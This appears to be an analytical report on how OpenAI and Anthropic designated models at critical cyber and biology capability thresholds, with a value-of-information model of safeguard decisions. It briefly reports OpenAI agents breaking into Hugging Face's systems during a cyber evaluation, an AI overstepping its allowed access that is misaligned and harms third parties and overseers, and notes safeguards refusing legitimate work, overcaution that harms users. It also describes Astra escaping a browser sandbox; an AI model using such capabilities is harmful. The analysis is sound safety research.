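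On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It cited its June 2025 biology announcement as a precedent. But because a Critical model needs safeguards during development too, an unresolved result could now interrupt research as well as a launch. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

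Some of the pauses that summer had another cause. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the response to both events together:

- a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for release;
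- a hold on the largest planned training run of that type;
- a pause on many other jobs until staff had moved them to more secure systems.

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. Because the incident and the finding about Astra overlapped, it is impossible to say how much of the delay the precaution alone would have caused.

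Astra's level remained in doubt for 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the model met the Critical threshold and explained why. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI distrusted the result because the model might have seen the flaws in training. In one task, Astra had failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling another.

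The company therefore built a new test set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, and in the process it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Specialists then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, including one that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

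Biology has no equivalent of this evidence. The cyber threshold describes something a model does by itself, and testers can watch it do that on real software inside a closed environment. They therefore have little need to infer danger from proxy tests, the step that took up most of the argument in 2025. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's cyber thresholds include no comparison with what people could do without the model, so the company needed no control group. In biology, it would have had to show how much the model helps a beginner on a task that no one can ethically test.

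OpenAI's threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, while the published results concern browser software and one operating system. Its experts therefore had to decide that those examples were representative. But a software maker could confirm each success by reproducing the flaw, and OpenAI was reporting the two new flaws to the people who maintain the software. An outside biologist had no comparable way to check the claim that Opus 4 was close to a threshold.

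OpenAI judged the new safeguards sufficient to release Astra despite its Critical label. The release began on 3 September, with the model's strongest cyber abilities reserved at first for a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As with biology, the safeguards also affect some innocent users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

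Anthropic had no comparable decision to make, because its policy has no cyber threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, the 2025 version said that attacks by advanced models could pose serious risks but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Even without a threshold, Anthropic restricts some cybersecurity help. It released its newest model in two forms on 1 September 2026, and the general-use form, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards against certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

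## Would better measurement have changed the decisions?

A test can improve a decision only if one of its possible results would make the company choose differently. The *value of information* is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, if someone answers a question before deciding. For the choice of whether to designate a model, simple algebra gives this value from four quantities. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published all four, so the numbers below are illustrative except where they come from a named source.

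### A small model of the choice

The four quantities are:

- *p*, the probability that the model is over the capability threshold;
- *C*, the cost of the stronger safeguards, including delays, lost sales and refusals of legitimate questions;
- *L*, the expected harm if the company releases an over-threshold model without those safeguards;
- *e*, the share of that harm that the safeguards would prevent.

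A company that releases the model under ordinary safeguards should expect harm of pL. A company that designates the model pays C for certain and should still expect the harm that gets past the safeguards, p(1 − e)L. Designating is better when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL, or p > C/(eL).

If the safeguards cost 1% of the harm they would prevent, the company should use them whenever the chance of danger is above 1%.

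Suppose a company plans to designate its model, and a perfect test becomes available. With probability p, the test shows that the model is dangerous, and the company designates it as planned. With probability 1 − p, the test shows that it isn't, and the company saves C. The perfect test is therefore worth (1 − p)C, and no real test can be worth more. If p is so low that the company would otherwise have released the model normally, the perfect test is worth p(eL − C), because it helps only when the model is dangerous.

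Real tests only shift the probability that a model is dangerous. The strength of a reassuring result is how many times more likely it is from a safe model than from a dangerous one. Dividing the odds of danger, p/(1 − p), by that number gives the new odds. With p = 0.3 and e = 1, the odds are 3 to 7. If C is 1% of L, the company should stop designating only when the odds fall below 1 to 99, which takes a result with a strength of about 42. If C is 20% of L, the odds only have to fall below 1 to 4, which takes a strength of about 1.7.

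| Cost of safeguards (share of L) | Better choice at p = 0.3 | Evidence that reverses it | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | designate | 42 to 1 for "not over" | 0.7% of L |
| 20% | designate | 1.7 to 1 for "not over" | 14% of L |
| 30% | a tie | any | 21% of L |
| 60% | ordinary safeguards | 3.5 to 1 for "over" | 12% of L |

Better measurement is most useful when the decision is close, and adds little when the safeguards have very few drawbacks, because the company should then use them for almost any test result.

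An imperfect test can be worth nothing. In the earlier example, the careless test clears four in ten dangerous models and the careful test clears one in twenty. A safe model is about twice as likely as a dangerous one to pass the careless test, and about 18 times as likely to pass the careful test. If C is 1% of L, passing either test can't reverse the decision, so neither test has any value. If C is 20% of L, the careless test is worth 3% of L and the careful test 11%, close to the 14% for a perfect test.

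### The case that better tests would have changed little

This case depends on L being enormous. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to convert test results into an estimate of harm for one scenario, in which one person or a very small group causes an epidemic. He assumed that AI had enabled a further 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and had also helped with planning. In his model, this raised the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he valued at roughly $100 billion. Six specialists and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

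Anthropic was earning a little over $2 billion a year from Claude when Opus 4 came out. If the ASL-3 safeguards had cost a tenth of that, C would have been 0.2% of Righetti's figure. If they had cost all of it, C would have been 2%, and with p = 0.3 Anthropic would still have needed evidence of about 21 to 1 to justify leaving them off.

A sceptic could reasonably have started with a much lower p. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the early trials and found that every study with an internet-only comparison group had reported a statistically non-significant increase in risk. One was a trial by the research organisation RAND, in which 45 people drew up plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such studies and reports that OpenAI's 2024 trial with 50 experts and 50 students found at most mild uplift. Someone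 who put p at 5% on this evidence should still have designated Opus 4 if C was 1% of L. Two people whose estimates of the danger differ sixfold can therefore reach the same decision, so further studies to settle their disagreement would hardly be worthwhile.

The record mostly suggests that better measurement would not have changed Anthropic's decision, since the company had chosen the stronger safeguards for Opus 4 before testing it. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and "at reasonable costs".

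The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues allows a stricter check, because it resembles the measurement that decision-makers lacked in May 2025. Suppose they had known its main result, 4 completions among 77 people with AI models and 5 among 76 without. Suppose also that "over the threshold" meant what Righetti proposed, a trial in which AI adds ten percentage points to the success rate. Using the best-fitting baseline in each case, the result is roughly 38 times as likely if the models made no difference as if they added ten points. That is just under the 42 to 1 needed when C is 1% of L.

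But this calculation assumes that the trial reflects the worst case, which Hong and colleagues warned against. If there is a 10% chance that the trial would have come out the same way even for a dangerous model, the 38 to 1 likelihood ratio shrinks to about 8 to 1, and p falls from 30% to about 5%. Designation would then still have been the better choice if it cost 1% of L, but clearly the worse choice if it cost 20% of L.

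The weakness of this case is that it justifies too much. If a 5% chance of danger is enough, it was probably enough for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and o3, which the companies released under ordinary safeguards. Either the companies thought the chance was very small for those models, or the safeguards were more burdensome than assumed here. Better measurement would have been useful either way.

### The case that they would have changed the timing or the safeguards

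When safeguards cost little, the bigger mistake is to leave a dangerous model without them. Suppose C is 1% of L, and a company releases a model normally when the evidence supports a 20% chance that it is over the threshold. The company saves 1% of L but should expect harm of 20% of L, a net loss of 19% of L. A perfect test of a model that the company was going to protect anyway saves only 0.7% of L. On this argument, o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 needed better tests more than Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent did.

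The best evidence on this question concerns o3. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's virology questions, which most participants expected to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and placed below High, already matched such a team.

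A warning sign for o3 was available at about the time of its release, and getting it required only running a question set. OpenAI was instead comparing its models with the average human score, and nobody had agreed what should follow if a model matched the top team. This supports the view that a better test could have brought the designation forward by three months, but only if OpenAI had decided in advance what the result would lead to. Measurement may not have been the only reason for the delay. OpenAI's safeguards were unfinished in April, so designating o3 would probably have meant holding it back, and C would have been much larger than it was in July.

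The expert forecasters may also have misjudged what passing the virology test would mean. An expert who learns that AI passed it five years early can conclude that the danger is higher than expected, or that the test was a weaker sign of danger than it seemed. The laboratory trial, in which the models helped less than forecasters had expected, gives some support to the second conclusion.

Better tests across companies might also have caught a model such as o4-mini. Ho and Berg noted that independent evaluators may not get access to leading models before release, and that companies have little reason to hand over tests they can run more easily themselves. If one outside body had given every model the same trial, the results would have shown whether Opus 4 was unusual or just more thoroughly tested.

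Anthropic was already replacing Opus 4 with better models, which weakens the argument that better tests could have cleared it. Anthropic wrote that it remained uncertain partly because laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

A stronger argument is that better measurement could have changed which safeguards the companies chose. In the model above, a company either has safeguards or lacks them, but real companies choose among filters, account checks, limits on search tools and protection against theft. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent improved mainly at searching the literature. If the extra danger came from that improvement, controls on searching may have mattered more than another round of refusal training.

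*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that decision-makers do not currently need one unambiguous go/no-go answer from uplift studies, and it recommends combining the scores with observations of how people used the AI. Some volunteers in the study found that the AI interrupted them too often, or struggled to position the camera it used to watch them work. An uplift ratio would not show these problems, some of which will disappear as products improve.

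Better safeguards raise e, which can be worth far more than knowing p. At p = 0.3, raising e from 0.6 to 0.8 saves 6% of L, more than eight times the value of a perfect test of the model when C is 1% of L. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts suggests that a high e is possible. The median expert put the annual epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Protections against jailbreaks, closed weights and compulsory checks on DNA orders lowered that estimate to 0.4%, removing about 90% of the increase from AI. But the companies control only some of these measures, and the survey did not show how much those contribute.

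### The case that they matter most where precaution means holding a model back

A test is worth much more when a company does not have the safeguards it would need. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) did not allow the release of a model that needed unfinished ASL-4 protections, so C would have been the loss of the model itself, including everything its users would have done with it. When C is 20% to 30% of L, a perfect test is worth 14% to 21% of L, which is twenty to thirty times as much as when C is 1% of L, and even a careless test is worth having.

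Some safeguards at that level may not be available however much a company spends. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the strongest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". If e is near zero for the only available safeguards, C/(eL) is more than 1, and they are not worth using however dangerous the model is. The company then has to choose between withholding the model and accepting the risk, and it needs good evidence to make that choice.

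The Astra episode fits this argument. Once doubt about a threshold delayed OpenAI's own research, the company built new tests from recent software flaws and resolved the doubt within weeks.

In biology, companies have responded to expensive doubt by changing their rules rather than improving their measurements. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 although it had ruled out ASL-4 less clearly than it wanted, and three months later it stopped promising ASL-4 safeguards. If a company will release a model whatever its tests show, better tests can't change that decision, but they could still help persuade governments and rival companies. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to bring others along, but it reported that a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds had left it with a weak case for joint action. It also blamed slow governments and a political climate opposed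 to regulation, so better evidence might not have been enough.

Righetti predicted much of this in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a post first published in August 2024. He warned that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while many decision-makers still found the evidence too flimsy to justify costly measures. His reason was that failing a test suggests a model is safe, but passing one does not establish that it is dangerous. A company can therefore rely on such tests when it needs permission to carry on, but not to convince other people that everyone should stop.

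However, better tests cannot settle what a threshold means, and the higher biological thresholds are vague. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that on a very literal reading of its threshold for novel weapons, "many models already" gave the kind of significant help it described. Anthropic thought this reading missed the risk it cared about, and changed the wording the next month. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, similarly argues that thresholds in general are often fairly abstract and that testers can measure only proxies for them.

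Measurement also faces practical obstacles. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says it is hardest to measure how much a model helps people who are already top experts. A trial with beginners can recruit undergraduates, but a trial with the world's leading specialists in one kind of virus may have only a few dozen possible participants, who would differ greatly in skill. A company that waits until a model looks close to this threshold will have no time to solve these problems.

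### Objections to deciding this way

Some critics would say that a company which acts whenever it "cannot rule out" a harmful ability is following a rule that can only add restrictions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement by AI researchers, says that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful ability. If so, the rule applies to every model, including weak ones, and no result can show that a designation was a mistake. The record gives this objection a lot of support. Anthropic did not clear Opus 4 even on the planning trial, where the model scored below the rule-out line, and neither company appears to have lifted a designation.

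The model explains part of this. If safeguards cost little, a company should demand overwhelming evidence before it removes them, and one trial with a wide interval does not provide it. But a company can also say "cannot rule out" when the probability is only 0.1%, which is too low to justify safeguards that cost 1% of L. It could meet this objection by publishing its estimate of p or by saying in advance which result would make it lift the designation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes Miotti and Wasil's proposal to require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", a requirement the pair say is common in other high-risk industries. This is fair to developers only if they know roughly what evidence would be enough.

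Repeated precaution may also damage a company's credibility. A company that acts whenever p reaches 30% will be wrong about seven times in ten, even if its estimates are perfect. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that very conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies unnecessarily. Lost credibility can be added to C. If it were worth 10% of L, the total cost in the lowest-cost case would rise from 1% to 11%, and the evidence needed to reverse the decision would fall from 42:1 to about 3.5:1. Better tests would then be worth paying for even at the beginners' threshold.

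It is hard to say whether credibility has suffered. Nobody has shown that any designated model was safe, so there is no proven false alarm. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey shows that new evidence does little to change some people's minds. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the laboratory results, 30 did not change their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These estimates also cover laboratory accidents and attacks without AI, so they could not have fallen far even if everyone had decided that chatbots were harmless.

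The most serious objection is that the inputs are guesses. Righetti estimates the harm at $10 billion to $1 trillion a year. The people who reviewed his model were uncertain by a factor of about 10 on the number of people able to make a virus, 100 on the risk of an epidemic and 1,000 on expected deaths. He found the evidence weakest on questions such as how many people would try, so even a perfect test of what a model can do would leave most of the uncertainty about L. The value of e is also uncertain. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. The share also falls if attackers can switch to a less protected rival model.

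If safeguards cost $200 million, harm is $1 trillion and e is 0.9, a company should designate a model whenever p is above 0.02%. If safeguards cost $2 billion, harm is $10 billion and e is 0.25, it should do so only when p is above 80%. The calculation does not determine which figures are right. But the case for precaution in 2025 holds even if one or two of the guesses are unfavourable. With safeguards that cost $200 million, harm of only $10 billion and an e of 0.5, the cut-off is 4%, well below 30%.

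The model also assumes that the company gives everyone's losses the same weight as its own. In practice, the company pays most of C, while people outside it would suffer most of L. A company that considered only its own expected losses might find the same safeguards too expensive, and would have less reason to look for evidence that it needed them.

### Where the research money should go

If precaution was a small burden in 2025, money would be better spent on testing the safeguards than on more precise tests of how much models help beginners, because companies would keep the safeguards whatever those tests showed. Researchers seem to have neglected safeguard testing, since GovAI points out that nobody agrees how to judge safeguards. The comparison between raising e and knowing p suggests that it is also the more valuable kind of measurement.

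If the main failure was catching models too late, companies need quick tests that feed directly into a decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that testers should start with the decision a test is meant to inform, then work out the threat, then design the tasks. The paper concerns cyberattacks, but its advice fits biology at least as well. SecureBio has a similar aim and describes briefing officials as turning technical work into "governance-ready inputs". Quick tests are easy to repeat, so a company could run them on every release, including the models it expects to clear. They work best if outsiders can compare the results, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a standard for what companies should report.

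Quick tests also stop being useful soon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that many question sets are close to saturation, and that uplift trials are harder and closer to the real risk. A company that runs only quick tests will keep replacing them without learning how much a model with a given score would help an attacker.

The higher thresholds are the best argument for slower, more basic research. *Construct validity* is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that people who evaluate AI have paid it little attention. Most disputes about the 2025 tests were about construct validity, such as how a score on a written plan relates to making a weapon. The Singapore statement also calls for better methods of bringing out a model's dangerous abilities, which would make a low score more convincing evidence that the model lacks them.

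*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research into whether AI models scheme against their users, accepts that adding every control can delay a study until it no longer matters, but concludes that researchers now put too much weight on speed. That seems right for questions about what a test means, because the answers should outlast any one model, but wrong for a test that has to inform a launch next month.

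Slow trials and quick tests are more useful together. A trial finishes too late to inform decisions about the models in it, but it can show how well quick test scores predict help in the laboratory. The models in the 2025 laboratory trial, which included o3, gave beginners modest help at most. o3 scored about 42% on SecureBio's virology questions, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 58%. A second trial would show whether the higher score goes with more help in the laboratory. Ho and Berg suggested running such studies regularly, for example every six months, since running one for each release would cost too much.

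Repeating the 2025 design would probably be a mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected 7% of people with AI models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If the control group stayed at 5%, a trial would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. Researchers would learn more by measuring how many people complete single steps, which more people can do, or how long each task takes, provided they chose these measures before the trial began.

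Better tests would also require agreement on what result should count as dangerous. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Righetti proposed a trial in which non-experts try to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI. He wanted people to agree on such a test in advance, so that a bad result would justify very costly measures. One reader asked what would follow if both groups succeeded. The reply was that this would be bad news, but safeguards on AI models would probably not be the remedy.

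Righetti left open whether a 5% success rate among participants would be alarming enough to justify drastic action, or only a 50% rate. In the 2025 trial, the internet-only group's success rate was already above 5%. Companies and governments could choose a threshold before the next trial for far less than the trial would cost.
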